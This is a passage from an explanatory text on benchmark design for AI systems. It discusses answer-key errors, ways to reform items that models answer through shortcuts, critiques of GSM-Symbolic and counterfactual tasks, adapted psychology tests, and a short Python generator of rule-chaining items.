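| Dispute over a contract | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | wrong | no |
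| Seating plan for seven guests | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | wrong | yes, level 4 |

Over all six items the system scores 50%, and it gets one of two right at both level 2 and level 3. Its logic looks shaky from level 2 upwards. The slice drops the newspaper item, where reading is the highest demand, and the contract item, where knowledge is. In what remains, the system succeeds up to level 3 and fails at level 4, which suggests that its logic is better than the average implied. (A real set would need many items at each level to support this.)

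However, the slice allows other demands to be as high as the target. The seating plan is at level 4 for both logic and volume, so the system may have failed because the puzzle was long. A stricter designer could require the target to be at least one level above every other demand, which would leave only the made-up animals and the coloured tokens. A margin of two levels would be safer because raters often differ by one, but none of the six items has that margin.

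A margin doesn't rule out shortcuts either, such as remembering the answer. The ratings describe how demanding an item is, not whether it can be answered another way, so designers also test whether systems can succeed with part of the item withheld. Unguessability isn't a factor in the slice, so a four-option question counts the same as an open one.

Zhou and colleagues use the slice mainly to estimate a system's abilities. They plot its success rate at each level, fit a falling S-shaped curve and define the ability as the level at which the system succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural science, the slice contained 3,785 of the 16,108 items. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the slice right, and its ability was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Because the average depends on how many items there are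 at each level, results from a single-capability dataset should include a score for each level as well as an average.

They acknowledge that the slice depends on which demands occur together in the collection, and that it may work less well when the items are less pure. In ADeLe, logic ratings correlate closely with ratings for learning and abstraction, so a system weak at abstraction could look weak at logic even within the slice.

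### Correcting answer keys

Reused items carry over any errors from the original benchmark. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2025) rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as an unclear question or a wrong answer marked as correct. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% had errors. They published the rechecked questions as MMLU-Redux.

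Errors in benchmark items matter more as systems improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent failures. In *GSM8K-Platinum*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) ran several leading models on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and read every problem on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. Of these 219 problems, they removed 110, corrected 10 and kept 99 unchanged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B each made 45 apparent errors on the original problems, but on the cleaned set Claude made 2 and Llama made 17.

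This method saves a lot of reading, but it misses any wrong answer key that all the models reproduce, perhaps because they memorised it. Reading a random sample of the remaining items would show roughly how many errors are left.

Zhou and colleagues automated more of the work by having GPT-4o rate the accuracy of each answer key from 1 to 5 and removing items with the lowest rating. A computer scientist who reviewed 50 of these supposedly wrong keys agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and couldn't tell for 62%. Some of the removed items may have been too hard for GPT-4o, in which case the filter also made the set easier. For rule-chaining items, a better option is to translate the rules into code and have a short program work out whether the conclusion follows.

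Scoring can be wrong even when a benchmark has no answer key. In SWE-bench, a system receives a description of a real problem in an open-source Python project and must change the code to fix it, and a set of tests then checks the result. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of these items (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). They flagged 38.3% because the description was too vague and 61.1% because the tests might reject valid solutions. The screening ruled out 68.3% of the items, and OpenAI published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one, though a different mix of difficulty may explain part of the gain.

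Even this careful screening missed many flawed items. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had re-examined 138 items that its models often failed and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Some tests required details of the solution that the task description didn't mention, while others checked for features that weren't part of the described task. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training.

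The 59.4% applies only to items that models often failed, so it overstates the problem in the full set. Even so, about 82 of the 500 items, or 16%, are flawed. A system that could solve every problem as described, but couldn't guess the hidden requirements, might score no more than about 84%. The flaws were hard to notice when models failed most items, so the items that the strongest systems still fail are worth rereading.

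### Checking the spread of difficulty

An existing test may cover only part of the range the designer needs. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a system calculates with larger ones. This is a serious gap if the target is arithmetic, but it helps if the target is finding the steps of a solution, because the problems then demand little skill at arithmetic.

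Scores change fastest with difficulty when items are near the limit of what a system can do. In OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, the easy part has logic demands mostly around level 3, and the hard part has more items at level 4. One 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 61.8% on the easy part and 13.3% on the hard part. Reusing only one part would therefore give a misleading picture of the model.

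Prunty and colleagues wanted about 20,000 items for profiling systems on abilities that matter at work, and they planned the spread of levels before choosing the items. They had GPT-4o rate 200 items from each candidate dataset to estimate how common each level was. Their target distribution gave a weight of 0.7 to these observed shares and 0.3 to an equal share for every level, so that rare, difficult items wouldn't disappear. The same formula would work for the rule-chaining set. If only 4% of the available items have five rules and the set covers four chain lengths, the target share for five-rule items is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 25% = 10.3%.

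They also limited each dataset to 10% of the selection to keep the quirks of any one source from dominating the results. They later removed datasets that they couldn't score automatically, which left 19,576 items from 22 sources and pushed the largest source, FANToM, slightly over the limit, to about 11%. They dropped another 41 items that lacked valid ratings, so the final battery had 19,535.

Even with nearly 20,000 existing items, the battery couldn't measure each ability separately. Every item required language, nearly always at level 1 or 2, and difficult items tended to require many abilities at once. The researchers merged the 16 remaining abilities into eight groups because scores on these items gave little basis for distinguishing the abilities within a group. The sources also lacked highly demanding items, so no item in the battery reached level 5 on any of the final scales, and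 few reached level 4.

Zhou and colleagues used only benchmarks on which models at the level of GPT-4 scored below 75%, to avoid filling the collection with trivial items. This left very few easy items for telling weak models apart.

### Recording what the selection left out

A designer who filters items should report how many each step removed and why. Zhou and colleagues started with a random sample of up to 500 items from each of 63 tasks, and their figures give this account:

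| Reason for removal | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting sample) | – | 21,996 |
| GPT-4o gave the lowest rating for the key's accuracy, objectivity or clarity | 3,534 | 18,462 |
| GPT-4o gave no usable demand ratings | 171 | 18,291 |
| Two grading models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right | 2,183 | 16,108 |

The three steps removed 27% of the sample, probably not at random. For example, two graders are more likely to disagree about a long or unusual answer than about a single number, so the last step may have favoured items with short answers. Publishing the removed items with their ratings would let others check whether those items were harder than the rest or came mostly from a few subjects. It would also help the designer, because an item that failed only because of its answer format or one piece of background knowledge may need just a small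 change.

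## Reforming items that almost fit

Some items call on the target operation but also have a forbidden demand or a shortcut that the designer could remove. The whale item, for example, has the right logical form, but a system can answer it from memory. To reform such an item, the designer changes as little as possible, fills in its demand table again and tests both versions on the same systems. The original is worth keeping because comparing the two scores helps to show what the change did.

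### Seven kinds of change

Each of these changes removes a demand or a shortcut, and each can bring in a new problem.

| Change | Example | What it removes | What it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the instructions | "Does it follow from these statements that whales are warm-blooded?" | Guessing whether the question is about whales or about the statements | Understanding "follow from" |
| Change the answer format | Accept any reply that clearly means yes or no | Replying in exactly one word | Scoring errors, if the program misreads a reply |
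| Supply a needed fact | Add "A dozen is 12" to Beth's problem | Knowing what a dozen is | Finding the fact in a longer text |
| Replace familiar content | Turn whales into an invented animal | Answering from memory | Handling unfamiliar words |
| Remove surface cues | Use the same words equally often in "yes" and "no" items | Answering from word patterns | Closer reading |
| Change the numbers | Give Beth 5 batches of 3 dozen and 15 people | Remembering that the answer is 6 | Harder arithmetic |
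| Ask for an intermediate step | Ask for Beth's calculation without the result | Calculating | Writing a well-formed expression |

Asking only for an intermediate step can also leave out part of the target capability. If the question were just how many cookies Beth baked, a system would no longer need to recognize that it must divide them among 16 people.

It helps to make one change at a time. If a designer changes the names, the numbers and the answer format together and scores fall by ten points, nobody can tell which change caused the drop.

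### Instructions and answer formats

Rewritten instructions may suit one system but not another. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), OpenAI's o3 got 96.7% of a set of deduction questions right with an ordinary prompt, 90.7% with a chain-of-thought prompt, which encourages step-by-step reasoning, and 100% with one worked example. DeepSeek R1 did slightly worse with the worked example (91.7%) than with the ordinary prompt (94.3%). That gap is only about eight questions in 300 and may be luck, but it is a reason to try new instructions on several systems before adopting them.

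The same problem can test different things depending on its instructions and scoring. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) use this in *CapTrack* to track what language models lose when developers train them further, for instance on legal or medical text. They build on 28 existing benchmarks because they consider a comprehensive new one impractical, given how quickly benchmarks go out of date. GSM8K problems have four roles. A correct answer counts towards knowledge and skills, and a correct answer to a reworded problem counts towards robustness. Attempting the problem at all counts towards willingness to answer. For the fourth role, the system must reply in a strict schema, such as a record with separate fields for the working and the answer.

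In the fourth role, format is the target operation, so the score is the parse rate, the share of replies that a program can read according to the schema. In Beth's problem, a reply with the wrong number of cookies in the right field would pass, while "Each person gets 6" in plain text would fail.

Scoring these abilities separately can reveal losses that a general test misses. After further training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and 0.7% higher on a test of following instructions, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

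Even when a test scores only the format, the mathematics can affect the result, because the two tasks can interfere with each other. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, gave Llama 3 8B grade-school problems after eight worked examples, as is usual for GSM8K. When they changed how the examples laid out their solutions, the model's accuracy dropped sharply and many of its replies were empty. They suggest that the model had to follow an unfamiliar format while solving the problem and failed at both. A test of format should therefore use easy problems, and a test of reasoning should use a format that the systems can follow easily.

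### The whale item, before and after

The original item was:

> All mammals are warm-blooded; whales are mammals; are whales warm-blooded? (Only a one-word reply counts.)

Changing the instructions, the content and the answer format gives:

> If something is a plim, it is a norp. If something is a norp, it is a wib. Does it follow from these rules that every plim is a wib? (Any reply that clearly means yes or no counts.)

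A system can't answer from memory whether plims are wibs, but it now has to keep three meaningless words apart. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and an invented word often takes several tokens. A system might mix up norps and plims and get the answer wrong even though it can chain rules. A simple reading question, such as "According to the first rule, what is a plim?", would help detect this.

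Another way to block memory is to combine ordinary words arbitrarily:

> If a tile is red, it is square. If a tile is square, it is heavy. Does it follow from these rules that every red tile is heavy?

The designer could also contradict what the system knows:

> All mammals are cold-blooded. Whales are mammals. Does it follow from these statements that whales are cold-blooded?

The correct answer is "yes", but a system that relies on memory will answer "no", so the reply gives some evidence of how the system reached it. The item now also requires the system to set aside a known fact, which can be an obstacle. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four language models of the time on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in plain English. The models did better when more of the premises were true and when the correct answer matched their prior judgment of the conclusion.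 Neither factor should affect a system that only follows the logic.

Here is the new demand table:

| Version | Read the statements | Chain two rules | Know about whales | Keep invented words apart | Set known facts aside | Reply in one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, solved from the rules | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Original, solved from memory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plims | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
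| Red tiles | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold-blooded whales | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Status in this dataset** | permitted | target | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted |

The red tiles are the best choice for the main set because they add no new demand. The plims are useful as a second version. If a system does equally well on both, the invented words probably aren't lowering its score.

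The tile item still needs a matching "no" item that doesn't introduce a surface cue. In the "yes" item, the word "square" appears in both rules. If the "no" items paired two unrelated rules, a system could answer correctly by looking for a repeated word. Reversing the second rule avoids this: "If a tile is red, it is square. If a tile is heavy, it is square." Each word appears as often as before, but the rules don't lead from red to heavy, so the answer is "no". A system that reads "if" backwards will get the item wrong, which is fair because direction is part of chaining rules.

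Items this short may be too easy for leading systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.7% with the ordinary prompt on the deduction questions that o3 and R1 answered, and all three models date from 2025. The two-rule items will mainly distinguish weaker systems from one another, so the set also needs its four- and five-rule chains.

### Removing matching words from a long text

A cue can also lead a system to the right place in a text. In one common test of long-text reading, the system must answer a question about a sentence, the "needle", hidden in thousands of words of other material. If the question repeats words from the needle, the system can find it by matching those words.

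*NoLiMa* (2025) keeps this design but uses questions that share as few words as possible with the needle. In one item, the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The opera house is in Dresden, which links the needle to the question.

Word matching no longer works, but the system now has to know some geography. Scores on short texts can show whether it does. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts, so it knew almost all of the facts, but it scored only 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. Most of that drop must come from the length of the text. Questions that repeated the needle's wording were much easier in long texts, which suggests that systems relied heavily on word matching in older tests.

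The test is still very hard for small models. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. On a more conventional long-text question set, it scored 85.2% and 75.4%. The two tests differ in more than shared words, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of word matching. The low score at 4,000 tokens may also be because the model lacks the necessary facts.

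One result in the same study suggests that missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. Adjusting how the models use information about each token's position raised the score of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens. This change is unlikely to have taught the model where opera houses are, so the model probably knew many of the facts already and had trouble finding the needle.

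*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) further modifies the reformed items. Systems must cite the needle as well as answer, so a lucky guess at the character's name is no longer enough, though the items now also test citing. Some versions add a second needle that agrees with general knowledge, and others add one that contradicts it. In the Yuki example, the second needle might place the opera house in Dresden or in Madrid. The Dresden sentence would supply the missing fact, while the Madrid sentence would test whether the system follows the text or its memory. If the question named the same city as the added sentence, the two would share a word, so supplying a fact can restore the kind of cue that the earlier reform removed.

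### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

Changing the numbers in a problem is a popular defence against memorised answers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. In a template for Beth's problem, the numbers of batches, dozens and people would be variables, with a formula for the answer:

$$\text{cookies each} = \frac{12 \times \text{batches} \times \text{dozens}}{\text{people}}$$

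A template also needs conditions on the values that fill it. Five batches of three dozen cookies make 180, which 15 people can share equally but 16 can't, so the program would reject 16 as the number of people.

The researchers checked that the original numbers met the conditions and produced the original answer. They read ten generated problems from each template, and after the experiment they reread every problem that fewer than two models had solved. These checks matter because a mistake in one template can spoil all 50 problems generated from it.

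GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on 100 math problems and on new versions of them with different names and numbers. Scores varied less when only the names changed than when the numbers changed. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. The paper suggests that some of the originals might have been in the models' training data.

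Templates can also produce problems at several levels of difficulty. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. The hardest version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes it $18. Average scores fell as the number of clauses rose. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that an extra clause doesn't always add exactly one step of reasoning, so the number of clauses is only a rough measure of difficulty.

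The best-known change by Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that looks relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The score of Phi-3-mini, a small model, dropped by more than 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, generally didn't restore its score. The researchers concluded that models were probably copying patterns of reasoning from their training data, and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

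### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Wu and colleagues made a deeper change by keeping a task's general procedure but altering an assumption that people usually take for granted. For example, they asked models to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. In base 10, 45 + 38 = 83. In base 9, 5 + 8 makes one nine and four units, so the solver writes 4 and carries 1, and the answer is 84. A system that understands carrying should be able to add in both bases.

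"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all long superseded, on 11 *counterfactual* tasks, which are familiar tasks with changed rules. They included chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of Python that numbers list positions from one instead of zero. The models usually beat chance on the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the familiar ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from almost perfect to almost zero.

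A model might fail such a task because it didn't understand the new assumption. Wu and colleagues checked for this with much simpler questions about the same assumption. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. A model that answers 20 after 18 understands that base 9 has no digit 9. The reading question about plims serves the same purpose.

Wrong answers can also show what mistake a system made. If a system adds 45 and 38 in base 9 and replies 83, it has probably used base 10. If it replies 74, it has more likely forgotten to carry. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses this kind of scoring for "off-by-one addition", in which examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5 imply that 3 + 3 = 7. It reports how often six models gave the off-by-one answer (7), the ordinary answer (6) or something else. The models gave the ordinary answer less often when they were given more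 examples.

### Why a score might fall

Scores may fall after a reform because the new items are harder, ambiguous or wrong, or the drop may be due to chance. A drop alone therefore doesn't show that the systems had been relying on familiar content. Researchers have criticized GSM-Symbolic on several of these grounds.

Chance explains more of the variation than it might seem. On one small model, Gemma2-9B, the best and worst of the 50 sets of 100 problems were a little over 12 points apart, and on Phi-3.5-mini about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such variation as a sign of fragile reasoning. But suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each problem right. Its score on 100 problems then has a standard deviation of

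$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or four points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, used the paper as a case study in why language-model research needs more careful statistics.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for why 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems. But the models all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most models would do better on them even if none had seen them before.

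Długosz and colleagues found evidence that the original problems were easier. They retested 20 of the models, all open and with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and accounted for the fact that the 50 versions of a problem share its basic difficulty. Even without a correction for testing so many models, only eight performed significantly differently on the new versions. The new versions also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close to the originals and had reported no significant increase. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for number size, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

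To look for the causes, they then changed the worked examples in the prompt. In one version, the examples contained short Python functions instead of solutions in words, so the model only had to write the calculation and a computer carried it out. For phi-2, the gap between old and new problems remained with both prompts in ordinary language but disappeared when it wrote code, which suggests that its trouble was with arithmetic. For gemma-2b, the gap disappeared when the examples began by listing the given quantities, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Długosz and colleagues thought that only two models were relying purely on learnt patterns. They present these explanations as hypotheses. With 100 templates, a study could also easily miss a real drop of two or three points in the other 12 models. Still, the results are a strong argument against a single explanation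 for all models.

The irrelevant clauses have a different problem, which is ambiguity. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't release those items, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones, which produced 945 usable problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was truly irrelevant and kept only 117. One rejected clause mentioned that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which might well change the total. One accepted clause mentioned unpaid leave in a month the question didn't cover.

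The drop on the unfiltered problems was almost the same as in 2024. On the filtered ones, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from no loss. GPT-4o was the same version that had done badly in the original study, so the improvement can't be due to newer models alone.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop, but a language model decided which clauses were irrelevant, and it may have kept the ones that are easy for language models to ignore. The second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two often disagreed. The drop disappeared with either selection, which makes the result more convincing. People would still be better judges, because the dispute is about what a reasonable reader would take the clause to mean. I would subtract nothing for Oliver's small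 kiwis, but a pupil might reasonably wonder why the problem mentions them.

Wu and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to counterfactual tasks, which is that the altered version may be harder. Base 11 has an extra digit to learn, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. In one of their music tasks, the model had to name a note from a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, which takes two steps instead of one.

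The results give some reason to think that difficulty alone doesn't explain the lower scores. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Base 16 needs six extra digits, so if only difficulty mattered, its scores should have been among the lowest. Giving GPT-4 sixteen worked examples narrowed its gap but didn't close it.

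A designer can also match the difficulty of the two versions directly. The sum 45 + 38 works well because it needs one carry and has a two-digit answer in both bases. For word problems, the designer can draw the new numbers from the same range as the old ones and compare the two distributions before testing any system. For rule chaining, both versions should have the same number of rules, in the same order, with sentences of similar length.

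Testing people on both versions gives another estimate of how much harder the reform made the items. Suppose people score 97% on the whale items and 92% on the plim items, while a system scores 98% and 80%. The system's extra drop is

$$(98 - 80) - (97 - 92) = 13 \text{ points}.$$

Those 13 points reflect something that affects the system more than people. It may be reliance on familiar content or trouble with invented words, and the tile items would help distinguish the two. The comparison is fair only if people have enough time. Wu and colleagues expect that people could handle the altered tasks given time to think and revise, but they didn't test this.

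The designer should also solve every reformed item again without looking at the old answer. Replacing "mammal" in one rule but not in the other would break the chain and turn a "yes" into a "no". A program can make the replacement everywhere and work out the answer from the new rules, but it can't judge whether the English is clear. At least two people should therefore answer a sample independently, and the designer should reread any item they disagree on. If most of the rewritten items fail these checks, as most of the irrelevant clauses did, it may be quicker to write new ones.

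## Creating new items

If existing benchmarks contain no five-rule chains, researchers have to create them. They can ask experts to write items to a specification, adapt a laboratory task from psychology, use a program to generate items from a template, or have a language model draft them. Each method tends to add its own unwanted demands or shortcuts.

### Experts writing to a specification

Experts need more to work from than the name of a capability. The operational definition and the demand table tell them what an item may require, and a quota tells them how many of each kind to write. For the rule-chaining set, the instructions might be:

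> Write ten items, each with three rules in the chain and two irrelevant rules. Make the answer "yes" in five of them. Describe tiles with everyday adjectives. Don't mention real people, animals or places, and don't use "not", "only" or "unless".

Another expert then answers each item without seeing the key and marks the rules the answer depended on. If the two experts disagree, or if two of the three rules were enough to answer it, the writer revises the item.

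Writing items by hand suits capabilities that nobody can reduce to a program, such as noticing an unstated assumption in a legal argument. Writers can also imitate an existing set. GSM1k, for example, matches the style and difficulty of GSM8K. The main drawback is the time required. If an item takes 20 minutes to write and two people spend 10 minutes each checking it, 400 items take about 267 hours of work.

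Experts also make mistakes that are hard for them to notice. They fill in missing information without thinking, which may be how the puzzle about David and Ms. Lin came to depend on David knowing his own friend. They may make a simple item more interesting by adding a twist that introduces a new demand. A writer's habits can give away answers, for instance if items whose answer is "no" are usually longer.

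### Adapting laboratory tasks

Psychologists have spent decades designing tasks that isolate one mental ability. *CogBench* (2024) turned seven of their experiments on learning and decision-making into ten measures of how language models behave. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three well-known tests into a benchmark called NeuroCognition.

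| Test | What the test-taker does | Intended target | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's Progressive Matrices | Completes a 3 × 3 grid of patterns | Finding abstract relations | 81% with pictures, 43–44% with text |
| Spatial Working Memory | Finds tokens hidden in boxes | Keeping track of locations and using them | 0.90 out of 1 |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Works out a sorting rule that changes without warning | Cognitive flexibility | 0.78 out of 1 |

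For Raven's matrices, the researchers took 140 picture puzzles from an existing dataset and wrote a program that generated 200 text versions. Each cell of a text puzzle holds a short string, and the strings might get two characters longer from left to right.

In the box test, the test-taker opens one box at a time. Each token, once found, moves to a box that hasn't held it before, so a careful player never reopens a box that must be empty. The score is

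$$S = \frac{\text{tokens found}}{\text{tokens to find}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{avoidable errors}}{\text{valid guesses}}\right).$$

In the card test, the test-taker matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses the test-taker took to complete it, or zero if they never did.

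The biggest change for language models was giving them a record of every past move, whereas people normally have to remember which boxes they have opened. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that this removes one part of working memory, holding information, and leaves the other, using it to choose the next move. When they gave the record to 11 people, the average score on the box test rose from 0.900 to 0.981. Most of the difficulty for people had been remembering, so the adapted test measures something that people find easy.

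Of the ten 2025 models tested, nine had perfect scores on the easy text version of the box test. Most did far worse with pictures. GLM 4.6V's score fell from 1.000 to 0.000 because almost none of its 64 replies contained a readable guess. Grok 4.1 Fast's score fell from 1.000 to 0.014, and about 51 of its 64 guesses named a box that didn't exist.

Haznitrama and colleagues call these *grounding failures*, or failures of basic skills such as reading the grid, and distinguish them from *cognitive failures*, such as reopening an empty box. The distinction is useful, but the score obscures it because naming a nonexistent box counts as an avoidable error. Anyone who saw only Grok's score of 0.014 might conclude that it can't keep track of boxes.

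They conclude that people struggle to remember, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have, but this doesn't fit the strongest models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also had perfect scores on the hard text version, which has 12 boxes and two kinds of token. With pictures alone, GPT-5 scored 0.631 on the hard version, and adding text raised this to 0.989, so it probably had trouble reading the pictures. The conclusion fits Qwen3-VL-235B better, because that model scored 0.760 on the hard text version and made most of its errors by opening boxes that could no longer hold a token.

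A test validated on people needs new validation on AI systems because the original evidence is about why people succeed or fail. For example, people with schizophrenia tend to do worse on the card test, which supports its use as a measure of flexibility in people but doesn't explain why a model misreads a card. Psychologists can usually assume that an adult sees the boxes and can point to one, but for an AI system these are separate demands that may determine the score. The tests are also well known, so models' training data probably includes descriptions of them and how to solve them.

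NeuroCognition provides evidence that many models don't find the same things hard as people do. The human participants largely agreed on which versions of the box and card tests were harder, with a median rank correlation of 0.787 between pairs of people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but for the other eight models, the correlation with people was near zero or negative.

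The researchers also compared each test with an existing benchmark that they thought required the same ability. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, though only six models had results on both. The correlations for the box test (0.43) and the card test (0.24) were too weak to distinguish from zero with ten models. These results provide some support for the Raven's test and very little for the other two.

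### Generating items by program

A program can generate thousands of items and compute their answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 such generators, each with an automatic checker, for subjects such as algebra, logic and games. Their settings control difficulty (such as the length of a word to spell backwards), structure (such as the depth of a proof) and style (such as variable names).

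Separate settings for each demand let a designer raise one while holding the others steady. *Reasoning Core* (2026) instead gives each generator a single difficulty setting, which adjusts factors such as proof depth, number of variables and plan length. A single setting is convenient for training a model on gradually harder problems, but less useful for diagnosing failures.

This short Python program generates rule-chaining items:

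```python
import random

WORDS = ["red", "square", "heavy", "smooth", "cold", "striped",
         "hollow", "shiny", "damp", "magnetic", "old", "thick"]

def make_item(chain_length, irrelevant, yes_share):
    words = random.sample(WORDS, chain_length + 1 + 2 * irrelevant)
    path, rest = words[:chain_length + 1], words[chain_length + 1:]
    rules = list(zip(path, path[1:]))
    answer = "yes" if random.random() < yes_share else "no"
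    if answer == "no":                          # reverse one link
        i = random.randrange(chain_length)
        a, b = rules[i]
        rules[i] = (b, a)
    rules += list(zip(rest[::2], rest[1::2]))   # irrelevant rules
    random.shuffle(rules)
    text = " ".join(f"If a tile is {a}, it is {b}." for a, b in rules)
    question = (f"Does it follow from these rules that "
                f"every {path[0]} tile is {path[-1]}?")
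    return text + " " + question, answer
```

The program picks random adjectives, links some of them into a chain and, for a "no" item, reverses one link. It then adds the irrelevant rules and shuffles everything. `make_item(3, 1, 0.5)` asks for three rules in the chain, one irrelevant rule and an even chance of "yes". It can produce these two items:

> If a tile is cold, it is heavy. If a tile is damp, it is square. If a tile is striped, it is cold. If a tile is heavy, it is old. Does it follow from these rules that every striped tile is old? (Yes)

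> If a tile is hollow, it is thick. If a tile is shiny, it is magnetic. If a tile is hollow, it is smooth. If a tile is red, it is smooth. Does it follow from these rules that every red tile is thick? (No)

The keys are correct, but the generator has a serious flaw. When the chain has two or more rules, a system could get every item right without following the chain, just by checking whether any word is the condition of two rules or the result of two. In the "no" item, "hollow" is the condition of two rules and "smooth" is the result of two, while the "yes" item has no such repeats. This pattern holds for every item the program can make with a chain of that length, because reversing a link always creates a repeat and an intact chain never contains one. The earlier pair of red-tile items has the same flaw.

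To fix this, the designer can put two chains of equal length in each list of rules, one intact and one with a reversed link in the middle, and write two items from the list, one asking about each chain. The answer is "yes" for the intact chain and "no" for the other, so a strategy based only on the rules is right exactly half the time. The chains need at least three rules because, in a two-rule chain, the reversed link always involves a word from the question. Either the starting word would then never appear as a condition or the final word would never appear as a result, which would give away the answer.

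In the new version, items with longer chains still contain more text. An item with two five-rule chains has ten rules, while one with two three-rule chains has six. If scores fall as chains get longer, the cause may be the extra text. With a longer word list, the designer can add irrelevant rules to the shorter items until every item has ten.

Patterns in the answer options can also reveal the correct answer. In NeuroCognition's text puzzles, the program makes the seven wrong options by altering the correct one, such as by swapping two characters or removing one. Suppose four of the options are 2468, 2486, A468 and 246. A model could find the correct answer, 2468, by taking the most common character in each position, without looking at the puzzle.

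Models also answered the same puzzles in their own words, without answer options, so they couldn't use this shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 56.0% to 38.5%, while GPT-5's rose from 54.0% to 60.5%. Claude may have been using the shortcut, or it may have found it easier to eliminate wrong answers than to construct a right one.

Stojanovski and colleagues say that generating fresh items removes concerns about memorisation, but a system can still learn a pattern without memorising any item. With the settings above, the tile program can generate almost 16 million different "yes" items, all with the same sentence structure and giveaway. Reasoning Gym is also a library of training data, so some systems may already have been trained on items from its generators. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model on the algorithmic tasks, its algebra score rose from 24% to 53%. The increase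 may reflect a real gain in ability, but such training makes comparisons with systems that haven't had it harder to interpret.

In the early-2025 test by Stojanovski and colleagues, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 63.5% on the hard settings. Moving from easy to hard settings lowered its scores by 71.9% on code and 33.8% on graph problems. The researchers think such drops suggest shallow skills and learnt solution templates. However, even a reliable system scores much lower on longer problems if every step must be right, as in the earlier ten-additions example.

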